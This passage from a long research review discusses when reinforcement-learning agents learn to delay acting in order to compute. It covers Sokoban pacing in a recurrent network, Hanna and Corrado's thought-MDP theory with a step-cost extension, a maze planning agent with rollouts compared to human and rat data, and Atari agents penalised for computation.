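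Such a habit might persist if it did little harm or if training had not yet removed it. But it can't explain why the network solves some levels only after waiting. The benefit of waiting also appears on human-designed puzzles and in the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand, so it doesn't depend on regularities of the level generator. The cycle counts, however, come only from generated levels. Counting cycles on the human-designed puzzles would show whether the network circles there too.

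Walking also changes the network's input by moving the robot to a new position on the board, and the new input might help more than the extra time. The substitution experiment is fairly good evidence against this explanation. An agent can also use its own movements as cues for what to do next, but a recurrent network needs such cues less because it can store the same information in its hidden state.

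In the levels where the later moves did change, the new images the agent saw while circling may have mattered. One could test this by forcing the agent through a different cycle of the same length. If only the computing time matters, the different cycle should lead to the same later moves as the agent's own cycle about as often as standing still does.

### Accidents, and the missing baseline

Any agent that chooses its moves partly at random will sometimes step the wrong way and come back. The DRC's training includes a small bonus for keeping its move probabilities spread out, so that it goes on trying alternatives. Some cycles are therefore bound to be accidental.

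A small amount of randomness would be enough to produce all the early cycles. If the cycle count covers the whole validation set, about 0.14 cycles per level start by step 4. An agent that took a stray step and returned on roughly 3% of its early moves would produce the same number.

If slips happened at a constant rate, they would be just as common after six thinking steps, but in the experiment three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. Constant slips can therefore explain at most the remaining quarter, or less than 1% of moves. But the rate may not be constant. A network with an unfinished plan may well give several moves similar probabilities, then strongly favour one once the plan is complete. In that case the slips are a form of indecision, and waiting would prevent them too.

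To find out how many cycles are accidental, we need a network that can't benefit from circling. The ResNet is an obvious candidate because it starts from scratch at every step. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write that, being stateless, it "cannot exhibit the pacing-behavior". This is true if pacing means circling to gain time to compute, but the ResNet can still walk in circles. They don't report how often it does, and nobody else appears to have published a count.

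Comparing the two networks' cycle counts is only informative if both draw their moves at random according to their probabilities. A network without memory that always took the most likely move would repeat its first cycle until the time limit, so the levels it solved would contain no cycles and many of its failures would consist mostly of cycling. The count should also exclude anything that happens after the last box reaches a target, as the no-op analysis did.

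The ResNet is a weaker player than the DRC(3,3), so it might circle more just because it makes more mistakes. A closer match is the memoryless DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels. It solved around 95% of the easy levels, and an ordinary DRC(1,1) has the same layers and differs only in keeping its hidden state. If the ordinary network circled much more than the memoryless one, memory would have to play a part in the circling. The comparison should use ordinary levels, because the medium set contains only levels that the memoryless network failed.

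### Putting off a penalty

An agent that expects something bad may delay simply to postpone it. Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards from their analysis for this reason. In their theory, a thinking step earns zero reward, so if every real action earned a negative reward, the agent would do best to think forever.

Circling in Sokoban offers no such escape, because the agent pays for each step of the circle. Let W be the value of circling forever. The agent pays 0.1 now and is then in the same position one step later, so

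W = −0.1 + 0.97W

W = −0.1 / 0.03 ≈ −3.3

Circling until the 120-step limit has a value of −3.25, almost the same as the −3.3 for circling forever. By the formula from the first section, a step of delay loses c + (1 − γ)V, which becomes a gain only when V is below −c/(1 − γ), also −3.3. Delay therefore helps only if the agent's expected return is lower than it would be from circling forever. A competent agent should almost never be in that position, since it can nearly always choose to circle. Even the failed level in the worked example has a higher value, −1.79.

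The only other penalty is −1 for pushing a box off a target. Delaying it by one step reduces it to −0.97 in present value, but this gain of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.1 penalty for the extra step.

A lower step cost would weaken this argument. At 0.01, circling forever has a value of only −0.33, and waiting one step loses less reward than the 0.03 it saves on the penalty for moving a box. But an agent normally removes a box from a target because it expects a larger reward afterwards, and waiting delays that reward too. Postponement becomes a serious possibility when there is no step cost, because an agent then benefits from putting off any future with a negative value.

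### The explanations compared

Indecision is the hardest of these explanations to separate from pacing, because it fits nearly all the same results.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would help to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indecision | The agent turns back in the two-route level | Networks replace walking with cheaper no-ops, unless they learned to stand still while undecided | Whether the agent follows its current plan as a cycle begins |
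| Start-up | Most cycles start within five steps | Most levels have no cycle, and some cycles start late | Wiping the hidden state in mid-level |
| Deeper processing without planning | The ResNet matches the DRC on harder levels at equal ordinary scores | Editing stored paths changes the agent's moves | How the network detects that a box will block another |
| Static world makes delay cheap | Walking is reversible and nothing else moves | None, but useless steps still lose reward | Cycle counts in MiniPacman and Boxworld |
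| Opening habit or new observations | The agent trained on levels from one generator | Waiting helps on human-made levels, and standing still usually replaces walking | Cycle counts on human-made levels |
| Accident | A few stray moves per hundred would produce enough cycles | Waiting removes three quarters of early cycles | Cycle counts in a network without memory |
| Postponement | None | Circling forever is worth −3.3 | Settled by the calculation at a step cost of 0.1 |

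## A theory of when reward learning selects thinking

An agent can learn pacing only if reward training preserves steps that earn nothing themselves, because of their effect on later choices. Hanna and Corrado derive general conditions under which this happens. They didn't develop their theory for Sokoban, and it has no step cost, but one is easy to add, and the result is directly relevant to whether step costs encourage deliberation.

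### Thinking as an action

Theorists usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of environment states, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and a discount factor. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

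Hanna and Corrado extend the Markov decision process (MDP) with an internal thought state, written τ (tau), and a set of thought actions that change it. They call the result a thought MDP. On each step the agent observes the environment state and the thought state, then chooses either an environment action or a thought action.

| | Environment action | Thought action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment state, s | May change | Stays the same |
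| Thought state, τ | Stays the same | May change |
| Reward | Depends on s and the action | Zero |
| Delay to later rewards | One step | One step |

The agent sees the whole environment state, so it doesn't need the thought state as a memory. The thought state only affects which action the policy picks. One can therefore think of the policy as a set of sub-policies, one for each thought state, and of a thought as a switch between them.

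The theory also assumes that each thought leads to one definite thought state, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can reach a positive reward from anywhere.

### Why an optimal agent never thinks

Write v(s, τ) for the value of being in environment state s and thought state τ. Proposition 4 of the paper states that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an optimal policy does think in (s, τ). It must act eventually, because thoughts earn nothing and a positive reward is within reach. Say it acts after k thoughts, in thought state τₖ.
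2. The k thoughts earn nothing and delay everything else by k steps, so v(s, τ) = γᵏv(s, τₖ), which is less than v(s, τₖ).
3. The environment doesn't respond to thought states. A policy that made the same moves without leaving τ would earn v(s, τₖ) in full.
4. That policy is better, so the original one was not optimal.

Discounting is enough to produce this result without a step cost. The proof's third step assumes that whatever a policy does after thinking, some other policy can do immediately. This is clearly true for a lookup table, where one can copy an entry from one row to another. It is less clear for a neural network, which can do only a limited amount of computation per step.

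### Why a learning agent might

Proposition 4 describes the end of learning. Hanna and Corrado study the learning process itself by analysing policy iteration, an idealized procedure that most model-free methods approximate. It alternates between evaluating the current policy in every state and improving it. The improvement step picks the action in each state that would be best if the agent followed the old policy afterwards.

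In state (s, τ), an environment action looks worth its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A thought that leads to τ′ looks worth γv(s, τ′). Suppose the policy currently acts in (s, τ), and the improvement step replaces that action with the thought. The thought must then have beaten every environment action, including the current one, which is worth v(s, τ). So

γv(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

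and, because γ is below 1, v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ). This is Theorem 5: learning selects a thought only if it leads to an internal state from which the current policy already earns more. With γ = 0.9, it must earn at least 11% more.

Thoughts in this model give the agent access to better behavior that its policy already contains, but they don't compute anything themselves. Whether thinking emerges therefore depends on the policy that learning starts from. If the agent behaved identically in every thought state, learning would never select a thought.

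An example with ten states shows how both results can hold. The states form a row with a reward at the right-hand end, and the agent can step left or right or switch between two thought states. At first its policy always walks left in one thought state, τ₀, and always walks right in the other, τ₁. The discount factor is 0.9. If the reward is 1, the choices open to an agent in τ₀ have the following values in the first two rounds of improvement:

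| Distance to the reward | Step right, round 1 | Think, round 1 | Step right, round 2 | Think, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 steps | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In round 1, an agent two or more steps away gains nothing by stepping right, because the old policy would turn it back on the next square. Switching to τ₁ takes it to the reward, so learning selects the thought. By round 2, the policy is correct on the last square before the reward, so an agent two steps away does better by walking than by switching to τ₁. Three steps away, the two choices tie, so there is no reason to change the policy there until the next round.

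Thinking corrects the whole route at once, while direct learning corrects it one square per round. Hanna and Corrado found that after four rounds the agent walked straight to the reward from nearby states but still thought first in distant ones. After ten rounds it had stopped thinking altogether, because further learning had made thinking unnecessary.

The same reasoning applies to several thoughts in a row. If an improvement step selects two consecutive thoughts, each must lead to a better thought state than the last. Thinking stops when the gain from another thought no longer makes up for the delay.

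Real agents learn from trial and error, so they also have to stumble on a useful thought before they can learn to repeat it. Hanna and Corrado consider an untrained policy that reaches a goal with probability p₀ without thinking and p₁ after a particular thought, and that takes this thought with probability q. Thinking makes the goal easier to find if q × p₁ is greater than p₀. (Strictly, these are minimum probabilities, and the result concerns an upper limit on the difficulty of learning.)

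To test whether language models meet the condition in Theorem 5, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven models to add sets of five four-digit numbers, with and without the correct partial sums written out. Accuracy was at most 7.2% without the partial sums and between 28.5% and 96.1% with them, but the partial sums left only one of the four additions for the model to do.

### Adding a cost to every step

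The extension in this subsection is not in Hanna and Corrado's paper. Suppose every step costs c, whether the agent acts or thinks, and let v include all future costs. Learning then selects a thought only if

−c + γv(s, τ′) > value of the best immediate action

where the immediate action's value includes its own cost. The thought must at least beat the current action, which is worth v(s, τ). This gives the break-even formula from the first section, with thought states in place of hidden states. If the values stay fixed, a higher cost raises the bar for thinking.

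The values don't stay fixed, though, because a higher cost also makes long episodes worse. Suppose the episode would last n more steps under the current behavior and m more steps after the thought. Let v₀ stand for the values without any step cost. The thought then beats the current action if

γv₀(s, τ′) − v₀(s, τ) > c(γⁿ − γᵐ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

If the thought saves no later steps, the right-hand side is positive and the cost discourages thinking. If it saves exactly the one step it takes, the cost has no effect. If it saves more than one step, the right-hand side is negative and the cost encourages thinking.

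With the Sokoban settings (γ = 0.97 and c = 0.1), the bar rises by 0.04 if the level takes 30 steps either way. If one thought turns a failed run of 120 steps into a 30-step solution, the bar falls by 1.21. But that thought would be worthwhile even without the step cost, because in the worked example from the first section it would raise the reward before costs from 1.46 to 6.34, after allowing for the delay. The step cost can change the decision only where the other gains and losses nearly cancel.

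In some tasks, agents have a reason to think only because acting has a cost. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained agents to choose between a fast learned policy and a planner. Each action had a cost of 1, and planning k steps ahead added 0.5k. The agents could increase their return only by lowering the total cost of reaching the goal, so without the cost of acting they would have had nothing to gain from planning. When the researchers raised the cost of planning, the agents planned less.

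Charging only for environment actions creates a different problem, because thinking forever can then be better than acting. In the ten-state example, suppose each move costs 0.2 and thoughts cost nothing. Walking to the reward is worth 0.04 from four steps away but −0.16 from five. Thinking forever is worth zero, so from five steps away the best policy is never to move. If thoughts also cost 0.2, thinking forever is worth −2, and walking is better from every state. The assumption that no reward is negative excludes this kind of procrastination.

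The Sokoban networks retrained with a no-op that carries half the penalty of a move fall between these two cases, because standing still forever gives them a return of about −1.67.

### A small test in a gridworld

Theorem 5 requires a policy that already contains something better, and Hanna and Corrado suggest that agents might get such a policy by first learning several tasks. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent can move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C, and the letters have no effect on the grid.

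They first trained a transformer, a network that here bases each choice on the whole history of the episode, to imitate a demonstrator. On each step the demonstrator had a 25% chance of picking a new letter, A or B. It then took a shortest route to the lower right corner for A or the upper left corner for B. The trained network therefore kept changing direction between the two corners. The letters it output stayed in its history, so they could influence where it went next.

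The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents on a new task, C, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They compared four kinds of agent, with five training runs of each.

| Agent | Pretrained on A and B | Can output letters | Learning of the new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained-Think | Yes | Yes | Fastest |
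| Pretrained-NoThink | Yes | No | Much slower |
| Scratch-Think | No | Yes | None |
| Scratch-NoThink | No | No | None |

The pretrained agent that could output letters spent about 30% of its steps on them at first. This share fell during training and settled at about 15%, or roughly two letters in a 14-step episode. One trained agent output A, walked to the lower right corner, output B and walked to the upper left.

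This agent had little left to learn from reinforcement learning except when to use each letter. Before that training, the researchers forced pretrained networks to output A at the start and B at the first corner, and blocked letters on all other steps. The networks then solved the new task in virtually every episode. This fits Theorem 5 well, though the researchers had deliberately built the link between letters and behavior into the pretraining. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

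According to Proposition 4, an optimal agent would walk both legs without any letters. The trained agent kept using them, but it would have gained little by dropping two steps from a successful episode. Repeating the experiment with several step costs, including zero, would show whether a cost makes the letters disappear sooner or changes how fast the agent learns to use them. This would take little compute, since the original ran on a laptop.

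### Moves that act as cues

Surprisingly, the pretrained agent without letters learned the task. Hanna and Corrado found that ordinary moves could trigger the pretrained behavior too. After moving down two or three times in a row, the agent tended to continue to the lower right corner. During pretraining, a run of downward moves usually meant that the demonstrator was heading there, and the network had learned to continue the pattern.

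Such moves change both the agent's position and its history, which works like a thought state. Learning was slower without letters because the agent had to discover a suitable sequence of moves, which is harder to find by chance than a single letter.

Something similar happens in language models. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and trained them on mathematics problems with the reasoning mode switched off. The largest model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its direct answers also became nearly three times as long and contained ten times as many phrases such as "wait". Resetting the small part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes removed 75% of the improvement. Reward had apparently taught the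 model to use its existing reasoning ability in its direct answers, the only kind of output still available to it.

The Sokoban agent's circles could also be cues, but standing still instead usually led to the same later moves, so the path it walked probably doesn't matter for most circles.

### How the Sokoban network differs

In a thought MDP the agent either acts or thinks, while the DRC updates its hidden state on every step, whatever the agent does. Hanna and Corrado note that thinking in the DRC is computation that the policy carries out, while in their theory it is an action that the policy selects. Pacing would combine the two, because the agent would select extra steps to get more computation.

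They also mention an alternative model in which the agent chooses an environment action and a thought on the same step. This is closer to the DRC, except that the DRC can't choose whether to think. It can delay an irreversible push by taking a k-step detour, which gives its hidden state k more updates before the push.

In a thought MDP, every thought delays the agent by a full step, but the DRC can also compute while the agent walks somewhere useful. The theory should therefore apply to the DRC mainly when a push is the only useful move available.

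Another difference is that the DRC learned a single kind of puzzle from random weights, without pretraining. The theory fixes the effects of thoughts in advance, whereas training gradually shaped both how the DRC's hidden state develops over extra steps and how the agent acts on it. The condition in Theorem 5 could thus be false at the start of training and become true once the network had learned to extend a plan from one step to the next. The benefit of forced waiting, which appears early in training, suggests that this happened.

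*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* argues, against Hanna and Corrado, that the value of extra computation doesn't depend on pretraining or on learning several tasks. Its main theorem shows that if one limit on computing time exceeds another by more than a logarithmic factor, there is a task with an optimal policy that runs within the larger limit, and every policy within the smaller limit does arbitrarily worse on that task. This proves that extra computation can be valuable without pretraining, but not that reward learning will teach an agent to use it. Hanna and Corrado are asking about the learning, and they offer pretraining only as a hypothesis about where useful thoughts come from. The DRC is a good reason to think that pretraining isn't always necessary.

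### When the best action takes time to compute

Thinking could remain useful after long training if the agent's capacity is limited, because the third step in the proof of Proposition 4 may not hold. An agent can act at once on the result of its thinking only if it can produce that result without thinking. Before its first move on a new Sokoban level, the DRC can extend a path by only about nine squares from each end, so it can't complete a route much longer than 18 squares. The network may recognize a good first push in other ways, but on some levels the best policy it can represent may still involve a delay.

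An experiment in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* comes close to testing this. In a grid puzzle where an agent carries boxes to targets, one agent collected experience and a second learned only from that experience. The two ran different numbers of computing steps before each action. A learner with five steps did well even on experience from a one-step agent. A learner with one step did poorly on experience from a five-step agent, and worse than if it had collected its own. Good examples were evidently not enough for the learner with less computation. The researchers caution that learning from another agent's experience may itself have hurt the one-step learner, although the five-step learner did well despite learning that way.

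They also measured how much return the agent would lose by temporarily using one computing step instead of five. The loss peaked in the first half of the episode and then fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. Most of the Sokoban agent's cycles also start near the beginning, which fits with extra computation being most valuable early in the episode.

An agent may also think because it lacks information about the problem in front of it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) analyses an agent that can run simulations, at a cost of c each, before it commits to one of several options. Its expected payoff is the value of the option it picks minus c times the number of simulations. The optimal policy often runs simulations because the agent can't know their results in advance. When the agent compares an option with a known chance of success to one whose chance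 could be anything from 0 to 1, the optimal number of simulations is at most 1/(4c) − 3. This limit is 22 simulations at a cost of 0.01 and 247 at a cost of 0.001.

Hay and colleagues also show that an agent that checks only whether the next simulation would help enough to justify running it tends to stop too early, since it often takes several simulations to change a decision. A network learning to pace could have the same problem. If one extra step rarely changes its first push but six often do, the network has to discover the longer detour before it gets any benefit.

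Proposition 4 assumes that the policy could already contain the answer to every level, whereas Hay and colleagues assume that the agent has to find it out. Their assumption seems to better describe a network that encounters a level for the first time.

Hanna and Corrado also describe a limit on how many tasks an agent can master. They cite the "big world hypothesis", which *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) summarizes as the idea that an agent may lack the capacity to learn the fixed optimal solution and should keep adapting instead. An agent that has forgotten or never learned a rarely used skill might use thoughts to adapt the skills it has. This matters more for agents with many tasks than for one that trains only on Sokoban.

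### Why thinking might fade

In one experiment, Labiosa and Hanna let the fast policy learn from the planner's moves while the agent was learning when to plan. The agent eventually stopped planning completely in all three environments they tested, including a small box-pushing puzzle. As in the ten-state example, planning helped until the agent could act well without it.

Each environment in Labiosa and Hanna's study had only about 20 layouts by default, so the fast policy could probably learn the right moves for all of them. The DRC trained on 900,000 levels and was tested on others. Planning could remain useful indefinitely if the fast policy were too small to learn every good action, or forgot some of them, but Labiosa and Hanna leave that question open.

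The Sokoban results only partly fit a gradual fading of thinking. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the planning effect declined on medium levels but levelled off on hard ones after about 200 million training steps. This would happen if the DRC learned to handle medium levels, but not hard ones, within its first few steps. In the ten-state example, too, thinking disappears first where the remaining problem is short.

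However, the theory concerns waiting that the agent chooses, and the benefit of forced waiting would also decline if the network had learned to pause by itself. Counting cycles in copies of the network saved during training could distinguish these explanations. If direct learning replaces thinking, cycles on medium levels should become rarer as training continues, even among levels the network solves at every stage. If the network is learning when to pause, cycles should become more concentrated on levels where its first plan is wrong, and their total might rise. If limited capacity is the explanation, cycles should disappear on levels the network can work out in a step or two and persist on those it can't.

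## A maze agent that gives up acting time to plan

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network that can pause in a maze to imagine a route, and tracked how often it did so during training. The agent receives no penalty for thinking, but it has 20 seconds in each maze and can't collect reward while it imagines a route.

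### Moving or imagining

The maze is a 4 × 4 grid with walls, and an agent that walks off one edge reappears on the opposite side. Each episode starts with a random layout, a random start and a hidden goal. Once the agent finds the goal, it earns a reward and jumps to a random square. It can then keep returning to the same goal for more reward until time runs out.

The network has 100 recurrent units. At each choice it can move in one of four directions or perform a rollout, which means imagining a path:

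1. The network picks the square where it predicts the goal to be.
2. It draws a move from its own policy, predicts where that move would lead, and continues from the imagined square.
3. The rollout ends when the imagined path reaches the predicted goal, or after eight moves.
4. The network resumes from its real position and its earlier hidden state. As extra input, it receives the list of imagined moves and a signal for whether the path reached the goal.

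A move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120, so an episode without rollouts has room for 50 moves.

Training maximized the undiscounted sum of rewards over 8 million episodes, which covered about 3% of the possible mazes. The weights then stayed fixed, so the trained network can store what it finds out about a new maze only in its hidden state. Training also taught the agent to predict its next position and the goal's location, so it isn't model-free in the sense used for the DRC. No part of the training signal directly encouraged informative rollouts, so the agent had to learn from reward when to perform one and how to use the result.

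### What a rollout has to save

Moves and rollouts use up only time, so a rollout is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. A rollout takes 120/400, or 0.3, as long as a move, so it has to shorten the route by more than 0.3 moves on average (this calculation isn't in the paper). In Sokoban, a pause helps mainly by preventing a push that would make the puzzle unsolvable. A wrong turn in this maze only wastes a few moves, but a rollout is short enough that saving those moves justifies it.

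The size of the reward for reaching the goal cancels out of this calculation, because doubling it would double both what the agent loses during a rollout and what it gains from a shorter route.

A penalty for each second would not affect the agent's choices either, because every episode lasts 20 seconds and the total penalty would always be the same. A fixed penalty for each choice would discourage rollouts, because 166 rollouts fit into the time that 50 moves take and would incur more penalties. An explicit step cost therefore couldn't encourage planning here, and the agent learned to plan without one. It did so under time pressure, though. With unlimited time and no discounting, the agent would lose no reward by thinking or by taking a wrong turn.

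### When the agent thinks

The trained agent performed a rollout on about 30% of its choices. That implies roughly 19 rollouts and 44 moves per episode, so the agent gave up about six moves to plan. The percentage isn't much of a discovery, because Jensen and colleagues set the duration of a rollout at 0.3 of a move so that the agent would use rollouts regularly, as they explain in a 2023 preprint of the paper.

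The timing of the rollouts is more informative, because the agent learned it in training. The agent performed more rollouts when it was far from the goal and just after a jump to a new square. While still searching for the goal, it performed more as it saw more of the maze. Its prediction of the goal's location was then more likely to be right, so an imagined route was more useful.

The agent was also about 10 percentage points more likely to perform another rollout after one that missed the goal than after one that reached it. This agent can thus use the signal for whether the imagined path reached the goal to detect when its plan isn't ready, whereas the DRC would have to learn to detect this by itself.

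Early in training, the agent learned to choose rollouts less often than chance. It then used them more, and later less again. Jensen and colleagues suggest that rollouts become useful only once the network can predict the maze and use the results, and become less useful as its immediate choices improve. The late decline is consistent with direct learning gradually replacing planning.

The team also compared networks with 60, 80 and 100 units. At the same level of reward, smaller networks used more rollouts, which suggests that limited capacity contributes to rollout use, as well as limited training. The team expects in the preprint that an infinitely large network with unlimited training would not use rollouts at all.

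### Content or extra time

To measure the benefit, Jensen and colleagues changed the rollouts of the trained agents and counted the rewards. The preprint gives the averages for five agents:

| Rollouts allowed | Rewards per episode |
| --- | --- |
| When the agent chose them | 7.54 |
| Same number, at random times | 6.75 |
| None | 6.54 |

The agent collected 15% more reward with rollouts, even though they left it less time to move. Per reward, it performed about 2.5 rollouts, which together took as long as 0.75 moves, and needed about 1.8 fewer moves. Rollouts at random times provided only about a fifth of the benefit, so most of the benefit depended on when the agent chose to perform them.

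The comparison probably overstates how much an agent gains from rollouts, because these networks had learned to rely on them. A network trained without rollouts might have learned to make better immediate choices.

Another test resembles the forced waiting in Sokoban. Just after the agent first found the goal, the team made it perform a set number of rollouts, then prevented any more and counted the moves it took to return to the goal. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed. But 15 rollouts take as long as 4.5 moves, which is longer than many routes in such a small maze. When the agent could choose when to perform rollouts, it rarely performed more than a few in a row.

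The team then repeated the test with the results of the rollouts set to zero. The hidden state still updated the same number of times, but the improvement was much smaller. The agent therefore benefits mainly from the content of the imagined paths and much less from extra recurrent computation. The DRC, by contrast, gains from extra updates alone. The maze network may also have been capable of learning to do this, but it never had to, because every rollout during training returned a result.

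The content of the rollouts also changes the agent's choices in the right direction. From the same position and hidden state, the team sampled rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first move if that rollout had reached the goal, and less likely if it had not.

This resembles how reinforcement learning changes a network's weights, except that it happens in the hidden state, within a single episode. If h is the hidden state, R the reward from an imagined path and b the usual reward, the learning rule would change h in proportion to

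(R − b) × ∇ₕ log P(path)

The last term is the direction in which h must change to make the path more likely. The preprint compares this prediction with the network's actual response to the reward of a rollout, measuring their alignment on a scale from −1 to 1. The average alignment was 0.39 for the first imagined move, but fell to −0.11 when the team changed the network's input to indicate a different imagined move.

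### People in the same mazes

Jensen and colleagues recruited 100 people online to solve the same mazes under the same time limit, and analyzed data from 94 of them. Each person completed 40 ordinary episodes and received a small bonus for every return to the goal. In other episodes, the screen showed the best route. The team used response times from those episodes to estimate how long each person took to see the maze and press a key, and counted the rest of each response time in the ordinary episodes as thinking.

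They then made the agent follow each person's moves and recorded its probability of performing a rollout at every new square. People thought longer where the agent was more likely to perform one:

| Predictor of human thinking time | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 |
| Agent's rollout probability | 0.186 |
| Rollout probability, adjusted for distance | 0.070 |
| Rollout probability, adjusted for distance and step number | About 0.03 |

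A correlation of 0.186 accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in thinking times. Individual response times are too noisy for any model to predict very well, but distance alone predicts them better than the agent does, and the agent adds almost nothing to the prediction beyond distance and step number. People and the agent are similar mostly in that both think more on long routes and at the start of a new route.

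Almost any sensible planner would do that, so the correlation can't show that people imagine paths as the agent does. It also can't show that people learned when to think by trading time against reward, since they solved the task right after reading the instructions, while the agent needed millions of episodes. The correlation does support the claim that a learned trade-off between time and reward can produce roughly the human pattern. A better test would vary how much time each move takes. If people had to wait longer after each move, mistakes would waste more time, so both people and retrained agents should think more before moving.

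### Replay in rats

In the biological version of the theory, the recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex, and the network's predictions represent the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. When a rat stands still, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through its surroundings. Neuroscientists call this replay, and Jensen and colleagues propose that it works like a rollout.

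They reanalyzed recordings by Widloski and Foster from three rats over 37 sessions, with 187 to 333 neurons per session. The rats alternated between a fixed "home" location, which they had to learn in each session, and randomly chosen "away" locations. Before trips home, replayed paths crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through home more often.

When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, its first step matched the rat's next move 62% of the time, compared with 40% for other replays. The match rates did not differ significantly before trips to an away location, which the rat couldn't know in advance. This is good evidence that replay is related to the upcoming route, but a rat that already intends to go left may replay going left because of that intention.

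To get around this, the team looked at series of at least three replays before the rat moved. Later replays reached home more often, relative to other locations, than the first did. The increase was clear by the third replay (P = 0.009) but not by the second (P = 0.068). The same pattern could arise if rats tend to stop replaying after a success, because series of three would then mostly begin with failures. The team considers this less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

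Because of that delay, the rats also lost little or no reward by thinking. Their waiting time was unrelated to the distance home, unlike in the human experiment. The recordings can therefore suggest what a rat computes while it waits, but they can't show that it gives up reward to think.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether replay guides immediate choices. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a review, describes evidence on both sides. In one study it covers, replay was unrelated to the animal's next choice and represented previously rewarded places and places the animal had not visited recently. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces many findings without assuming that replay serves to improve behavior. In that model, replay mainly strengthens and reorganizes memories.

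### Later models

Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose a planner closer to the DRC, in which recurrent activity settles into a plan. They built a map of neighboring locations into the connections between the parts of the network that represent successive steps, and found that trained networks can learn similar connections. They suggest that replay during sleep or rest could help the brain learn such connections, a slower role than replay has in the 2024 theory. A reviewer of the paper objects that the network's inputs specify future rewards by time and place, and may already contain most of the planning.

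*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* compares a similar agent with recordings of human brain activity. Participants decided whether to accept offers whose value depended on a sequence of objects. Each object of the right kind was worth two points, and every other object was worth minus one. An earlier analysis had found signs that people simulated the sequence step by step, and the agent reproduced these dynamics. This is a more specific test than comparing thinking times because it examines what happens during the thinking.

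### Supplied and improvised delay

The maze agent was given an action labelled as thinking, which was designed to return useful information. It therefore didn't have to learn its own way to delay, as the Sokoban agent would have had to if it circles to gain time to plan.

| | Maze agent | DRC(3,3) in Sokoban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Way to delay | Rollout, supplied by the designers | Walking in a circle |
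| Price of delay | Lost acting time | Step cost and discounting |
| What the delay provides | An imagined path and whether it reaches the goal | More updates of the hidden state |
| Gain from extra updates alone | Small | 4.7 points on medium levels |
| Typical mistake | A wrong turn | A push that makes the level unsolvable |

A rollout is close to what Hanna and Corrado call a thought action. Rollouts make deliberation easy to identify because the experimenter can count them without guessing why the agent walked in a circle.

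Extra time at a decision point is much harder to interpret. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* describes maze agents that can rotate on the spot but have no special action for thinking. They spent more time at the junction than at the start, as rats often do. But the agent without recurrence did this too, even though it can't carry a computation from one step to the next. The agents may also need extra steps at a junction to turn.

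Researchers could use the maze task to test whether an agent learns on its own to delay acting when there is no step cost. They would train the network from the start with rollouts that take 120 milliseconds but return nothing, so the rollouts only provide extra updates of the hidden state. If the agent still learned to use them before difficult routes, and took worse routes when prevented from using them, it would have learned to deliberate from time pressure alone.

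## Agents charged directly for computation or delay

Experimenters can test how a penalty for computation or delay affects deliberation by changing the penalty and retraining the agent. Researchers have done this with several kinds of agent, most of which have a planner or a thinking action that their designers built in. Some studies subtract reward when the agent computes, while others let a clock or the game keep running while it thinks.

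### A price on choosing again

In an early example, *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari video games. Each agent learns a small set of options, behaviors that can last for many steps. A convolutional network without recurrence runs the current option, estimates the value of every option, and outputs the probability that the current one should end. The agent receives a penalty, η (eta), for switching to a new option and no penalty for continuing with the old one. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues nine times out of ten.

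Without the penalty, the probability of ending an option quickly rose to 100%, so the agents chose again at every step. This makes sense because an agent can always choose the same option again, so it loses almost nothing by choosing again and gains whenever another option is slightly better. With the penalty, the agent learns to end an option only when another is better by more than η. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of corridors, the agent trained with the penalty kept one option for long stretches and switched at certain intersections.

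The penalty also tended to improve play. Harb and colleagues tried nine combinations of penalty size and discounting in four games, and the penalized agent outscored the unpenalized one in 27 of the 36 comparisons. The results are erratic, though. In Hero, the unpenalized agent scored 2,625 and most penalized agents scored over 13,000, but one with a very small penalty scored zero.

These agents probably saved no computation, since the network had to process every observation anyway to run the current option. Choosing again didn't delay their next move either. The experiment shows that a penalty can change how often an agent reconsiders its choice of option, but not how a penalty affects whether an agent delays acting in order to think.

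In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) let Atari agents save computation by running the network less often. Their Compute DQN, which isn't recurrent either, chooses an action and how many times to repeat it. The network doesn't run during the repeats, so the agent can make between 1.5 and 12 decisions per second. Each decision carries a penalty equal to the average reward per decision that an ordinary trained agent earns in that game, so the ordinary agent's net reward would average zero.

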